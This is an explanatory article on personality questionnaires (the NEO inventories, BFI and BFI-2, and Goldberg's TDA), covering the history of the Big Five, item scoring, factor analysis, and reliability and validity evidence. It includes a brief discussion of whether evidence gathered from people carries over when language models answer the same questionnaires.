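# Personality questionnaires as measurement instruments: the reliability and validity of the NEO, BFI and TDA in people and in language models

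## What a personality questionnaire is and how its quality is judged

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements or adjectives. Respondents rate how well each one describes them, and a psychologist turns the ratings into scores on a few traits. A trait is a lasting tendency, stronger in some people than in others, to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Since the 1990s most personality researchers have worked with five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The NEO inventories, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and Lewis Goldberg's Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA) are among the best-known measures of the five. Psychologists wrote all three for people, but researchers now also give such questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and score the answers the same way.

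### The five traits

The table below draws on *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008). The table's last column lists behaviours that higher scorers on each trait reported doing more often, in a sample of 375 undergraduates.

| Trait | What it covers | Everyday behaviour that goes with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability, activity, assertiveness, positive emotion | Introducing oneself to strangers at a party |
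| Agreeableness | Altruism, trust, tender-mindedness, modesty | Lending books or class notes; consoling an upset friend |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, following rules | Arriving early or on time; checking a term paper for typing errors |
| Neuroticism | Feeling anxious, nervous, sad or tense | Getting upset when somebody is angry with one |
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of mental life | Learning something simply for the joy of it |

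Some behaviours were associated with lower trait scores. For example, the students who more often let dirty dishes stack up for over a day tended to score lower on conscientiousness.

These five traits are broad categories. Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, describes them as the top level of a hierarchy, with hundreds of narrower traits underneath. Facets are the narrower traits that a questionnaire scores separately, such as assertiveness within extraversion.

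### From answers to a score

Take two of the BFI's eight extraversion items, "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". Both complete the stem "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent writes a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) beside each. The first item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the extraversion score. The second is reverse-keyed: agreement has to lower the score, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. That turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2, and leaves a 3 where it was. (The 6 is just the sum of the two ends of the response scale. With answers from 1 to 7 it would be 8.)

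Someone who answers 4 to "Is talkative" and 2 to the reverse-keyed item "Tends to be quiet" has item scores of 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, which average 4. The full extraversion score averages all eight items, five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed. A scale is a set of items averaged in this way.

A score of 4 means little on its own. Psychologists mostly want to know whether one person ranks higher on a trait than another, and nearly all the statistics they use to judge a questionnaire describe differences between respondents.

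### Correlation and factor analysis

The basic statistic is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together across respondents. It ranges from −1 to +1. If people who rate themselves as more talkative also tend to rate themselves as more energetic, r between the two ratings is positive. The correlation between "talkative" and "quiet" is negative if more talkative people tend to rate themselves as less quiet. When r is 0, knowing a person's rating on one trait doesn't help predict their rating on the other using a straight line.

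Correlations between a trait score and any single behaviour are usually modest. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reviews work by Elleman and colleagues, who correlated the Big Five with 200 everyday behaviours. The ten strongest correlations for each trait averaged only .36 for extraversion and .18 for emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism). Planning a party correlated with both extraversion and agreeableness. Chapman and Goldberg had earlier searched 400 behaviours and found some links that no theory would have predicted, including one between intellect (a version of openness) and lounging around the house undressed.

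Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations among all the items. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how strongly the two are related. John and colleagues report loadings from a study in which ten psychologists described each of 280 men and women after an assessment weekend. "Talkative" loaded .85 on extraversion and "quiet" −.83; "organized" loaded .80 on conscientiousness and "careless" −.58.

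Suppose that each of these words loaded on its own factor only, and that the two factors did not correlate. Then the correlation between two words on the same factor would be the product of their loadings (for "talkative" and "quiet", .85 × −.83 = −.71), and the correlation between words on different factors would be zero:

| | Talkative | Quiet | Organized | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | – | −.71 | 0 | 0 |
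| Quiet | −.71 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Organized | 0 | 0 | – | −.46 |
| Careless | 0 | 0 | −.46 | – |

The four words fall into two pairs. Factor analysis reverses this reasoning by calculating the loadings from the correlations, and with real data it has to allow for small stray correlations where the table has zeros. The calculation uses only numbers, so the analyst has to name the first factor, and chooses "extraversion" after seeing the words "talkative" and "quiet".

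A factor of this kind describes a population. In *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications*, McCrae and John (1992) state that the "structure" of traits means how traits vary together across individuals, not how anything is organised inside one individual. So the finding that talkative people tend to be energetic does not imply that each person has a part that produces both talkativeness and energy.

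### From the dictionary to five dimensions

The Big Five came from a search through the dictionary. The search was based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another become single words in the language. Goldberg traces this hypothesis to Francis Galton, who consulted a dictionary in 1884 to estimate how many such words English had.

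In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made a full count of the words that describe people and found 17,953. Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, recounts how researchers shortened the list. Allport and Odbert set aside temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and words with little bearing on personality ("lean"), which left 4,504. Raymond Cattell grouped those into 160 clusters of near-synonyms, had 100 people rate one another on them, reduced the clusters to 67, and kept the 35 that other published studies confirmed. His factor analyses gave 11 factors in one study and 12 in another. Donald Fiske, using 22 of the same rating scales in 1949, repeatedly found five.

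In 1961 two US Air Force researchers, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, tried to settle the disagreement between Cattell and Fiske. They suspected it arose because Cattell had let the factors overlap and Fiske had kept them independent. They reanalysed eight existing sets of ratings, keeping the factors independent, and in all but one found "five relatively strong and recurrent personality factors and nothing more of any consequence".

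This result is striking, but the evidence for it was rather narrow. Johnson points out that four of the eight samples came from the Air Force's officer school and the other four were university students. Only one sample was female, and in that one the fifth factor split in two. All eight also used Cattell's rating scales, so any trait that Cattell had dropped could not reappear. Goldberg addressed this last concern in 1990 by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. According to John and colleagues, the first five factors were the same, and they hardly changed when Goldberg extracted more.

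Researchers disagree most about the fifth factor. Tupes and Christal called it Culture, later researchers renamed it Intellect or Openness, and Goldberg calls the disagreement "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". The fifth factor also has the weakest support outside English. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and 12 other languages and concluded that the Big Five replicate more clearly in some languages than in others.

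### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity are separate properties of a score. Reliability is the score's consistency across the items of a scale, across occasions for the same person, and across raters. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended trait.

A measure can be very reliable and still have no validity. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* gives a deliberately absurd example of a researcher who believes that index finger length reflects self-esteem and so measures people's fingers with a ruler. A second researcher, or the same one a week later, would get almost the same readings, but they would carry no information about self-esteem. A trait measure does need to be reliable, though, because scores that varied at random could not track a lasting trait.

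How consistent scores should be over time depends on what the questionnaire measures. The same chapter treats a correlation of .80 between two administrations as good for a trait that should be stable. Mood changes over a month, so a mood scale that gave the same scores throughout would be suspect.

Psychologists speak of several kinds of validity, but these are more accurately seen as kinds of evidence for one conclusion. Face validity, the weakest kind, means that the items look as if they measure the trait. Items can work without it. For example, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, includes "I enjoy detective or mystery stories" among its items for the suppression of aggression. Content validity means that the items cover the whole trait. An extraversion scale that dealt only with talking would leave out assertiveness and energy. Structural evidence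 comes from factor analysis, which tests whether the items group together as the scoring key assumes.

The other kinds of validity require a second measure. Convergent validity is a high correlation with other measures of the same trait, so BFI extraversion should correlate highly with NEO extraversion. Discriminant validity is a low correlation with measures of different traits. If BFI extraversion correlated just as highly with NEO agreeableness, there would be little reason to treat the two scores as measures of different traits. Criterion validity is a correlation with something outside the questionnaire that the trait should predict. For example, conscientiousness should predict school grades.

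### Answers that are systematic for the wrong reason

Random carelessness makes scores less reliable, which a researcher will notice. Answers that follow a rule that has little to do with the trait are harder to notice. Response bias is the general term for a tendency to answer towards one end of the response scale, or to choose one labelled option, regardless of the item's content.

Questionnaires include reverse-keyed items largely to offset acquiescence, a response bias towards agreement. Someone who marks 5 for both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" gets scores of 5 and 1 once the second item is reversed, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. If both items were forward-keyed, the same habit would give an average of 5, and the person would look like an extreme extravert.

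Reverse-keyed items fully offset a tendency to agree with every item only when they make up half of the scale. The BFI's openness scale has ten items, two of them reverse-keyed, so a respondent who marks 5 for every item scores (8 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 4.2. On the agreeableness scale, which has five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, the same respondent scores 3.2. These scores look like those of a curious, imaginative person of middling warmth, even though the respondent may not have read the items. The same answers a week later would produce identical scores, so retest reliability would not reveal the problem.

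John and colleagues describe a check for acquiescence that uses 16 pairs of BFI items with opposite meanings. The researcher averages each person's answers to these 32 items before reverse-scoring any of them. Someone who answers by content will tend to agree with one item in a pair and disagree with the other, so the average should be near 3. An average well above 3 indicates acquiescence, and the researcher can subtract that average from the person's answers before scoring the scales.

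This check does not detect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The flattering answer to "Does a thorough job" is 5, and to "Can be somewhat careless" it is 1. Both raise the conscientiousness score, but their average is 3, which passes the check. The Big Five are highly vulnerable to this bias because, as Goldberg observed, every factor except extraversion is closely tied to evaluation, with one end plainly better to have than the other. A respondent who wanted only to make a good impression would score as agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and open. Many people really do have these traits, so the questionnaire alone cannot distinguish them from respondents who are trying to look good.

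### Valid for whom

The usual reference on these matters is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American associations have published it jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The latest edition is from 2014, and a committee listed in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is now revising it. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, notes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate and adopts the one in the *Standards*, which defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose.

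On that definition, a questionnaire is valid for a particular interpretation of its scores, such as "adults who score higher on this scale are more outgoing", and for the kind of respondent who supplied the evidence. Each piece of that evidence may or may not hold in a different population. The items may no longer group in the same way, as with the fifth factor in Tupes and Christal's one female sample. Respondents may have different answering habits, or the scores may no longer predict what they did before.

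A language model is a much bigger change of population than any of these. It can mark "Is talkative" with a 4 as easily as a person can, and its answers can be scored in the same way. But a person can base that answer on years of conversations, and it is not obvious what a model can base its answer on. It is also unclear whether a researcher who wants correlations across many respondents should count each model, each conversation, or each character a model is told to play as one respondent. For the NEO, the BFI and the TDA, it is an open question how much of the evidence psychologists have collected from people still supports the same interpretation of the scores when the answers come from a model.

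## How the NEO, BFI and TDA were built and what they ask

Paul Costa and Robert McCrae developed the NEO from an older questionnaire, Goldberg took the TDA's words from the dictionary, and Oliver John and his colleagues based the BFI on what earlier Big Five studies had in common. The three instruments use different kinds of item, and scales with the same name do not always cover the same traits.

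### The NEO inventories

NEO stands for neuroticism, extraversion and openness, the only traits Costa and McCrae measured at first. In 1976 they ran cluster analyses, which group similar variables, on the 16PF, a questionnaire that came out of Cattell's dictionary work. They found extraversion and neuroticism, which most personality questionnaires cover in some form. Cattell's scales for being imaginative and experimenting convinced them that openness mattered too. According to John and colleagues, Costa and McCrae realised in 1983 that their system resembled three of the Big Five, and they added preliminary scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

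In the NEO Personality Inventory of 1985, the three original traits had six facets each, and the two added later had none. Costa and McCrae published a revised version, the NEO-PI-R, in 1992. It has six facets for every trait and eight items for each of the 30 facets, or 240 items in total. They developed it with middle-aged and older adults, whereas most of the dictionary studies relied on students.

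The short form, the NEO-FFI, has 60 items, 12 for each of the five traits, and does not score facets. Costa and McCrae chose items that loaded highly on one factor in the 1985 inventory, then adjusted the selection somewhat to cover the facets adequately.

The NEO-PI-3 is a later revision that replaces 37 of the 240 items. PAR, the publisher, recommends it for people aged 12 and over, including adults with less schooling. According to PAR, the matching short form, the NEO-FFI-3, replaces 15 of 60 items, partly to make the items easier to read. PAR's *NEO-PI-3 (Normative Update)* describes the current edition, which keeps the same items and scoring but updates the norms, the reference scores from a comparison group. PAR collected the new norms in 2024 from 1,855 people. Norms are used to convert a raw score into a T score, on which 50 is the group's average and 10 points is one standard deviation.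 The current edition also adds two optional scales for spotting respondents who present themselves too favourably or too unfavourably.

The NEO is a commercial product sold by PAR. A kit for the 240-item version costs between $473 and $860, and scoring is available only through PAR's website. Buyers normally need a health-care qualification and training in the use of such tests, according to PAR's page for the *NEO Five-Factor Inventory-3*.

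Researchers who want to measure the NEO's traits without these restrictions can use the IPIP-NEO. Its items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a large public collection of short statements. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, trace about 750 of the pool's items to a translation from Dutch, and about 500 more to a project on traits that blend two of the Big Five. The IPIP-NEO has ten statements for each of the NEO's 30 facets in its 300-item version and four in its 120-item version. It is meant to measure the same traits in different words, so it is a parallel measure rather than a free copy. A table on the IPIP website also lists a shorter substitute, a 108-item set that Tal Yarkoni assembled in 2010 to cover all 30 facets.

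### The TDA

Goldberg followed his large adjective studies with further factor analyses and kept only the adjectives that each defined a single factor. He published the resulting list of 100 in 1992. Respondents rate how accurately each word describes them, from 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 9 (extremely accurate).

The TDA has 20 adjectives for each trait, some describing its high end and others its low end. UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)* gives "active", "kind", "systematic", "unenvious" and "complex" as examples, one per trait. Goldberg calls the NEO's extraversion "surgency" and its openness "intellect", and he scores emotional stability instead of neuroticism.

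Goldberg's selection rule makes the five factors easy to reproduce, but it also removes the many ordinary descriptive words that belong partly to two factors. "Responsible", for example, combines conscientiousness with some agreeableness. The TDA's clean structure is therefore weaker evidence for five factors in the language than his earlier study of 1,710 adjectives, which still included such words.

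In 1994 Gerard Saucier checked how the TDA's 100 adjectives had performed in 12 datasets and kept 40, eight per trait. His shorter version, the Mini-Markers, has fewer difficult words and less overlap between scales, but it is slightly less reliable. Many comparisons of "the TDA" with other questionnaires use the Mini-Markers.

### The BFI and BFI-2

By the late 1980s, there were many versions of the Big Five. Researchers had called the first factor surgency, assertiveness and power, among other names, and it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about the trait or only about the label. To find what the versions had in common, John had ten judges study the factor solutions in all the major Big Five articles published by 1988. Each judge then independently sorted the 300 words of the Adjective Check List, an existing inventory, into the five traits or a sixth category, "other".

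At least nine of the ten judges agreed on where to place each of 112 words. John tested these words, which he called prototypes, on the psychologists' ratings of 280 men and women. The loadings for "talkative" and "quiet" came from the same ratings. All but one of the words loaded on the expected factor in the expected direction.

John, Donahue and Kentle built the BFI from these words in 1991. They based each item on one or two adjectives and added clarifying words, because people answer adjectives more consistently when they come with a definition or elaboration. According to Soto and John, the addition is commonly a synonym ("Is outgoing, sociable"), a definition ("Is relaxed, handles stress well") or a context ("Is a reliable worker"). John, Donahue and Kentle chose the final 44 items using factor analyses of answers from large samples of college students.

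The BFI had no facets, and some of its scales had far more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. Soto and John designed the BFI-2 to fix both problems. They chose three facets per trait. For four of the traits, one facet was central to the trait and largely independent of the other traits, and the other two facets added breadth. For extraversion, the central facet was sociability, and the other two were assertiveness and energy level. Soto and John did not expect any one facet of openness to be central.

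They then assembled 110 candidate items: the 44 originals, 19 reworded versions and 47 new ones. After testing these on 1,000 adults online, they kept 60, four per facet. Some of the rewording replaced hard words. "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" became "Values art and beauty", and the BFI's "Perseveres until the task is finished" appears as "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" in the copy of the BFI-2 at UC San Diego.

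Half the items on every BFI-2 scale are reverse-keyed. A respondent who marks 5 throughout, and who would score 4.2 on the BFI's openness scale, now scores (6 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 12 = 3 on openness and on every other trait. Soto and John also renamed two traits. Neuroticism became negative emotionality, because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness became open-mindedness, because non-psychologists often took the old name to mean openness towards other people. (The older names continue to serve here.)

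### One trait in three formats

The NEO's items are full sentences under copyright, so the NEO example below uses an IPIP statement instead. All three items concern assertiveness.

| Format | Where it is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single adjective | TDA | Dominant |
| Short phrase | BFI and BFI-2 | Is dominant, acts as a leader |
| Statement about behaviour | IPIP; the NEO's sentences are similar | (I) act as a leader |

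Soto and John wrote the phrase by joining the other two items. In their data from a sample of Oregon adults, "dominant" correlated more strongly with "assertive" (.46) than "Act as a leader" did (.36). But "dominant" also correlated −.25 with agreeableness, while "Act as a leader" correlated .25 with conscientiousness. The adjective alone suggests somebody a little overbearing, and the statement suggests somebody who takes on responsibility. Joining them makes it clearer which sort of dominance is meant, but the item is hard to answer for anyone who dominates conversations and never leads anything.

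Adjectives have other weaknesses. *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy* points out that many are unfamiliar or have several meanings, and contrasts "arbitrative" with the IPIP item "Am often asked by friends and family to help resolve fights". Some adjectives are hard to rate without a situation, such as "fearful" for a person who is afraid of heights but fearless in an argument. Phrases seem to help a little. John and colleagues cite a comparison by Colin DeYoung in which people rating the same person agreed somewhat more on the BFI's phrases than on single adjectives.

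Single adjectives are not clearly quicker to answer than short phrases. John and colleagues put the BFI at about 5 minutes, and the NEO-FFI and the 100-adjective TDA at about 15 each. That is roughly 7 seconds per BFI phrase, 9 per TDA adjective and 15 per NEO-FFI sentence. These are round figures, but they suggest that respondents may spend the time they save by reading a single word on working out what it means.

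Format might also affect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items. John and colleagues compared the BFI, the NEO-FFI and the 40-adjective TDA in 829 Berkeley undergraduates who had completed all three. The estimated variance in acquiescence between students was .106 for the TDA, .033 for the BFI and .013 for the NEO-FFI. The researchers had expected single adjectives and a nine-step response scale to produce more acquiescence. But much of the gap may come from the response scale alone, because answers from 1 to 9 cover twice the range of answers from 1 to 5, which multiplies the variance by four. Dividing .106 by four gives about .027, slightly less than the BFI's .033. The NEO-FFI, which uses sentences, still has the lowest variance.

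### Same trait names, different content

The "jingle fallacy" is the assumption that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name. The three instruments agree well on conscientiousness, but there is some reason to be cautious about equating their scales for each of the other four traits.

John and colleagues compared the content of the short scales by correlating each one with the six NEO-PI-R facets of its trait, in the same 829 students. The BFI and TDA extraversion scales had nearly identical patterns of correlations, highest with assertiveness (about .70) and lowest with excitement-seeking (about .35). The NEO-FFI extraversion scale correlated less with assertiveness and more with warmth and positive emotions.

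The clearest disagreement is over where warmth belongs. It is a facet of extraversion in the NEO, but all ten of John's judges put it under agreeableness, and "warm" loaded .82 on that factor in the psychologists' ratings. The NEO places warmth under extraversion at least partly because Costa and McCrae fixed the extraversion facets before they had an agreeableness scale. The students' data don't show which placement is better, since the NEO's warmth facet correlated above .50 with all three agreeableness scales and about .55 with extraversion on the BFI and TDA. Warm people tend to be both outgoing and kind, but a questionnaire with separate scales has to assign warmth to one of them.

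The NEO-FFI's 12 agreeableness items are spread very unevenly across the facets. Five come from altruism, three from compliance, two from trust, one each from tender-mindedness and straightforwardness, and none from modesty. John and colleagues argue that the BFI's nine items cover five of the six facets, including modesty. They count "Tends to find fault with others" (reverse-keyed) as a modesty item, which seems generous, since a person can be both boastful and uncritical. In their own data, none of the three agreeableness scales correlated as high as .30 with the modesty facet. The TDA scale is also relatively weakly related to trust and compliance.

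The TDA's neuroticism scale gives more weight to hostility than the NEO's and BFI's do, and less to anxiety, depression and vulnerability. For example, "Unenvious" is one of the TDA's words for emotional stability, whereas typical BFI items are "Worries a lot" and "Is depressed, blue". Somebody who worries constantly but rarely resents anyone would probably score as more neurotic on the BFI than on the TDA. The BFI-2 gives hostility even less weight than the BFI. Soto and John considered items about anger for its emotional volatility facet, but left them out because they fell between neuroticism and agreeableness.

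The questionnaires differ most in what they include in the fifth trait. Goldberg's intellect scale in the TDA emphasises ideas and imagination. The NEO's openness scale also covers feelings, willingness to try new activities, and values, so the NEO-FFI has items about foreign food and about religious authority in moral decisions. John and his colleagues tried items on conventionality and flexible behaviour for the BFI, but dropped them because they did not correlate well with the rest of the openness scale. A devout traditionalist who reads philosophy for pleasure could therefore score high on the TDA and the BFI but only moderately on the NEO. The BFI-2 measures intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity and creative imagination, which Soto and John found to be about equally central to the trait.

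None of these definitions is simply a mistake. The three instruments began with different variables, and Peabody and Goldberg assumed in 1989 that the choice of variables influences a factor structure far more than anything else does. Researchers also have no agreed list of facets that could settle the boundaries. John and colleagues compared three published lists, of 30, 18 and 16 facets, and concluded that they differ too much to be a consensus.

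### Choosing among them

The table lists the main versions. The times for the IPIP-NEO and the Mini-Markers are estimates that assume 7 seconds per statement and 9 per adjective.

| Questionnaire | Items | Response steps | Facets | Minutes | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-PI-3 | 240 | 5 | 30 | 30–40 | Sold to qualified buyers |
| NEO-FFI-3 | 60 | 5 | None | 10–15 | Sold to qualified buyers |
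| IPIP-NEO | 300 or 120 | 5 | 30 | About 35 or 14 | Free |
| TDA | 100 | 9 | None | 15 | Words published in a journal article |
| Mini-Markers | 40 | 9 | None | About 6 | Words published in a journal article |
| BFI | 44 | 5 | None | 5–10 | Free for research |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 5 | 15 | 10 or less | Free for personal and research use |

Free questionnaires circulate in slightly different versions, so the scoring key is worth checking. PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits*, which offers the BFI for use without permission, prints the item "Likes to cooperate with others" but omits it from the agreeableness key. Anyone who follows that key averages eight agreeableness items instead of the nine that John and colleagues use.

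In 2008 John and colleagues recommended the full NEO-PI-R when time is plentiful, the participants are well educated and used to tests, and the research question requires measuring facets. Otherwise they preferred the BFI, which they considered at least as efficient and easy to understand as the NEO-FFI and the TDA. John wrote the BFI, so he had a stake in this advice, but others can easily check the differences in length and reading difficulty. John and colleagues advised against ten-item questionnaires except in unusual circumstances, such as a national telephone survey, because saving a few minutes rarely makes up for the loss of reliability and validity.

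The newer versions change parts of this advice. Measuring facets no longer requires 240 items. The BFI-2 measures 15 facets in ten minutes or less, and Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* provides the form and scoring key for free. For most research, the BFI-2 would now be the natural first choice over the original BFI. It leaves out excitement-seeking, modesty, deliberation, impulsivity and willingness to try new things, so a study of risk-taking, for example, still needs the NEO-PI-3 or the IPIP-NEO. The NEO-PI-3 has also weakened the case for reserving the long form for well-educated adults.

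Soto and John have since produced two short forms of the BFI-2, with 30 and 15 items. The 15-item form has one item per facet, or three per trait. If people answer it at the same pace as the BFI, it takes about two minutes, about five fewer than the full BFI-2, so the 2008 objection to very short questionnaires applies to it almost unchanged.

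## Reliability of the three instruments in people

Shortening a questionnaire usually makes its scores less reliable, but how much less depends on the kind of reliability measured. Internal consistency is how closely a scale's items agree with one another on a single occasion. Retest reliability is how closely scores from one occasion match scores from a later one. A scale can have high reliability of one kind and low reliability of the other.

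### Coefficient alpha and omega

The usual index of internal consistency is coefficient alpha. Its standardised form needs only the number of items, k, and the mean correlation between pairs of items, r (after reverse-scoring):

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Alpha estimates how highly a scale would correlate with a second scale of the same length, made of similar items. Four items with a mean correlation of .30 have an alpha of 1.2 / 1.9 = .63, and eight items with the same mean correlation have an alpha of 2.4 / 3.1 = .77. The longer scale has a higher alpha because each item measures something of its own besides the trait, and these influences partly cancel out when the items are averaged.

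A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related. In *Psychometric Properties of the Chinese Version of the Neuroticism Subscale*, 5,494 undergraduates answered the NEO's 48 neuroticism items. The mean correlation between items was .18, but alpha was .91, which is what the formula gives. The eight-item facets within the same scale had alphas of .58 to .77.

Alpha assumes that every item reflects the trait equally strongly and that only the trait makes the items correlate. It comes out a little low if some items reflect the trait more strongly than others. It can come out too high if something else also makes items correlate, for example because two items are nearly the same question or a response bias affects many items.

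Omega drops the first assumption. The researcher fits a factor model, which lets the loadings differ, and for a scale with one factor calculates:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

Suppose four items load .80, .80, .40 and .40. The loadings sum to 2.4, so omega is 5.76 / (5.76 + 2.40) = .71. Alpha for the same items is .68. Scales with facets have two versions of omega. Omega total includes all the variance that items share, even if they share it only within one facet, while omega hierarchical includes only the variance common to all the items on the scale. In a tutorial on reliability, Condon and a co-author favour reporting both.

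The choice between alpha and omega rarely changes the reliability estimate much. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, the two differ by at most .01 for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Personality traits and self-control* reports a larger difference for conscientiousness on the Norwegian NEO-PI-3, with an alpha of .88 and an omega of .95.

### Similar alphas, different breadth

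John and colleagues calculated alphas for all three short instruments in the 829 Berkeley students. The last row of the table is worked out from their means.

| | TDA (40 adjectives) | BFI | NEO-FFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .88 | .86 | .82 |
| Agreeableness | .84 | .79 | .75 |
| Conscientiousness | .84 | .82 | .82 |
| Neuroticism | .83 | .87 | .87 |
| Openness | .83 | .83 | .76 |
| Mean alpha | .84 | .83 | .81 |
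| Items per scale | 8 | About 9 | 12 |
| Implied mean correlation between items | .40 | .35 | .26 |

On alpha alone there is little to choose between the instruments. But they reach these values with different numbers of items, and solving the formula for r shows how closely the items must agree:

r = alpha / (k − (k − 1)·alpha)

This gives .84 / (8 − 7 × .84) = .40 for the TDA and .81 / (12 − 11 × .81) = .26 for the NEO-FFI. If the NEO-FFI scale had eight items of the same kind instead of twelve, its alpha would drop to about .74, compared with .84 for the TDA.

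This fits how psychologists built the instruments. Each TDA adjective belongs to a single factor, while the NEO-FFI's items are spread over several facets and so have less in common. A low correlation between items can also mean that some items are poor, and the formula can't be used to tell a broad scale from a badly written one.

The NEO-FFI's openness scale shows how hard it is to tell whether a low alpha reflects poor items or a broad trait. John and Srivastava had found in earlier data that several of its items correlated weakly with the rest. These items came from the actions and values facets and included the ones about foreign food and religious authority. Someone can reject religious authority without being interested in trying new foods. Dropping the weak items would raise alpha, but the scale would then measure something narrower than what Costa and McCrae mean by openness.

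A plausible cause of the low alpha for NEO-FFI agreeableness is the scale's mixture of facets, since people who readily help others (altruism) don't always back down in a quarrel (compliance). John and colleagues don't trace the low alpha to particular items, however. The BFI's lowest alpha is also for agreeableness, so the trait itself may be part of the cause.

Longer versions have higher alphas, largely because they have more items. *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* lists the original values for the NEO-PI-R as .86 to .92 for the five traits and .56 to .81 for the facets. With 48 items per trait, the trait alphas imply mean correlations between items of only about .11 to .19. The BFI-2 had a mean alpha of .87 in each of two validation samples, 1,000 internet users and 470 students. With 12 items per scale, the implied mean correlation is .36, almost the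 same as the BFI's, so the gain over the BFI seems to come from the extra items.

### Agreement between two occasions

Retest correlations fall below 1 because of random error and real change in the respondents. After a very short interval people may remember their earlier answers, and after a long one some of them will have changed. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, consider about two weeks a reasonable compromise. They cite a study in which the median retest correlation for single items fell from .70 to .63 as the interval grew from one day to four weeks.

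The next table gives retest correlations for the five trait scores. The German NEO figures appear in *The Big Five Personality Traits and Brain Arousal in the Resting State*. The Slovak figure comes from a retest of 122 people by the psychologists who tested that translation. The BFI's three-month result comes from John and colleagues. *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003) reports the two-week result, from 114 Texas students. The BFI-2's developers retested 110 students.

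| Questionnaire | Items per trait | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-PI-R, German | 48 | 1 month | .88 to .91 |
| NEO-PI-R, Slovak | 48 | 3 months | Mean .81 |
| BFI | 8 to 10 | 2 weeks | .76 to .83, mean .80 |
| BFI | 8 to 10 | 3 months | .80 to .90, mean .85 |
| BFI-2 | 12 | 8 weeks | .76 to .84, mean .80 |

The BFI had higher retest reliability over three months than over two weeks. A longer interval cannot make people more consistent, so the samples must differ in some other way, and gaps of .05 between instruments tested on different people mean very little. John and colleagues also cite a middle-aged sample with a mean retest reliability of .74 on the BFI, with .79 for extraversion and openness and about .70 for the other three traits. They do not give the interval, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is measurement error and how much is change in the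 people tested.

The TDA's retest reliability is harder to estimate because researchers usually report only alpha, which doesn't require bringing the same people back. The meta-analysis *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* provides a rough guide. It pooled 848 retest coefficients from many Big Five measures and found means from .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion. These are lower than most figures in the table, so the table may somewhat overstate the questionnaires' reliability.

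Facet scores are generally less stable. Retest reliabilities for the German NEO-PI-R's facets ranged from .48 to .90 over a month, and those for the BFI-2's four-item facets averaged .73 over eight weeks.

### Which kind of reliability goes with validity

Repeating an item in different words can raise a scale's alpha. "Is talkative", "Talks a lot" and "Is chatty" would correlate very highly, but together they would measure talkativeness rather than extraversion. So the scale with the higher alpha may not be the better measure.

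In 2011, Robert McCrae and three colleagues tested whether the more reliable of the NEO-PI-R's 30 facets were also more valid, as judged by stability over years, heritability, and agreement between different people describing the same person. Facets with higher retest reliability did better on all three, but facets with higher alphas did not, as McCrae and Mõttus recount in *What personality scales measure* (2019).

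McCrae co-wrote the NEO, and some of its facets have low alphas, so it matters whether the result holds for other questionnaires. Henry and colleagues repeated the test on the HEXACO-100, which measures a six-trait alternative to the Big Five. René Mõttus is an author of this study too, so the replication is not fully independent. The researchers had 416 people answer the questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. They then compared the reliability of its 25 facets with the agreement between self-reports and acquaintances' reports, which an earlier study had measured in 2,863 pairs. Every facet has four items, so length could not explain any differences in alpha.

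Across the facets, retest reliability correlated .69 with agreement between self-ratings and acquaintance ratings, while alpha correlated −.07 with it. Sincerity, for example, had an alpha of .83 but the lowest agreement of any facet, .20. Unconventionality had the lowest alpha, .54, but a retest correlation of .78 and agreement of .36.

The case against alpha is a little weaker than it appears from these numbers. When Henry and colleagues used alphas from the same student sample as the agreement figures, the correlation between alpha and agreement rose from −.07 to .52. It fell to .24 when they controlled for retest reliability, whereas the correlation between retest reliability and agreement fell only to .56 when they controlled for alpha. Retest reliability is still more strongly correlated with agreement, but with 25 facets none of these correlations is precise.

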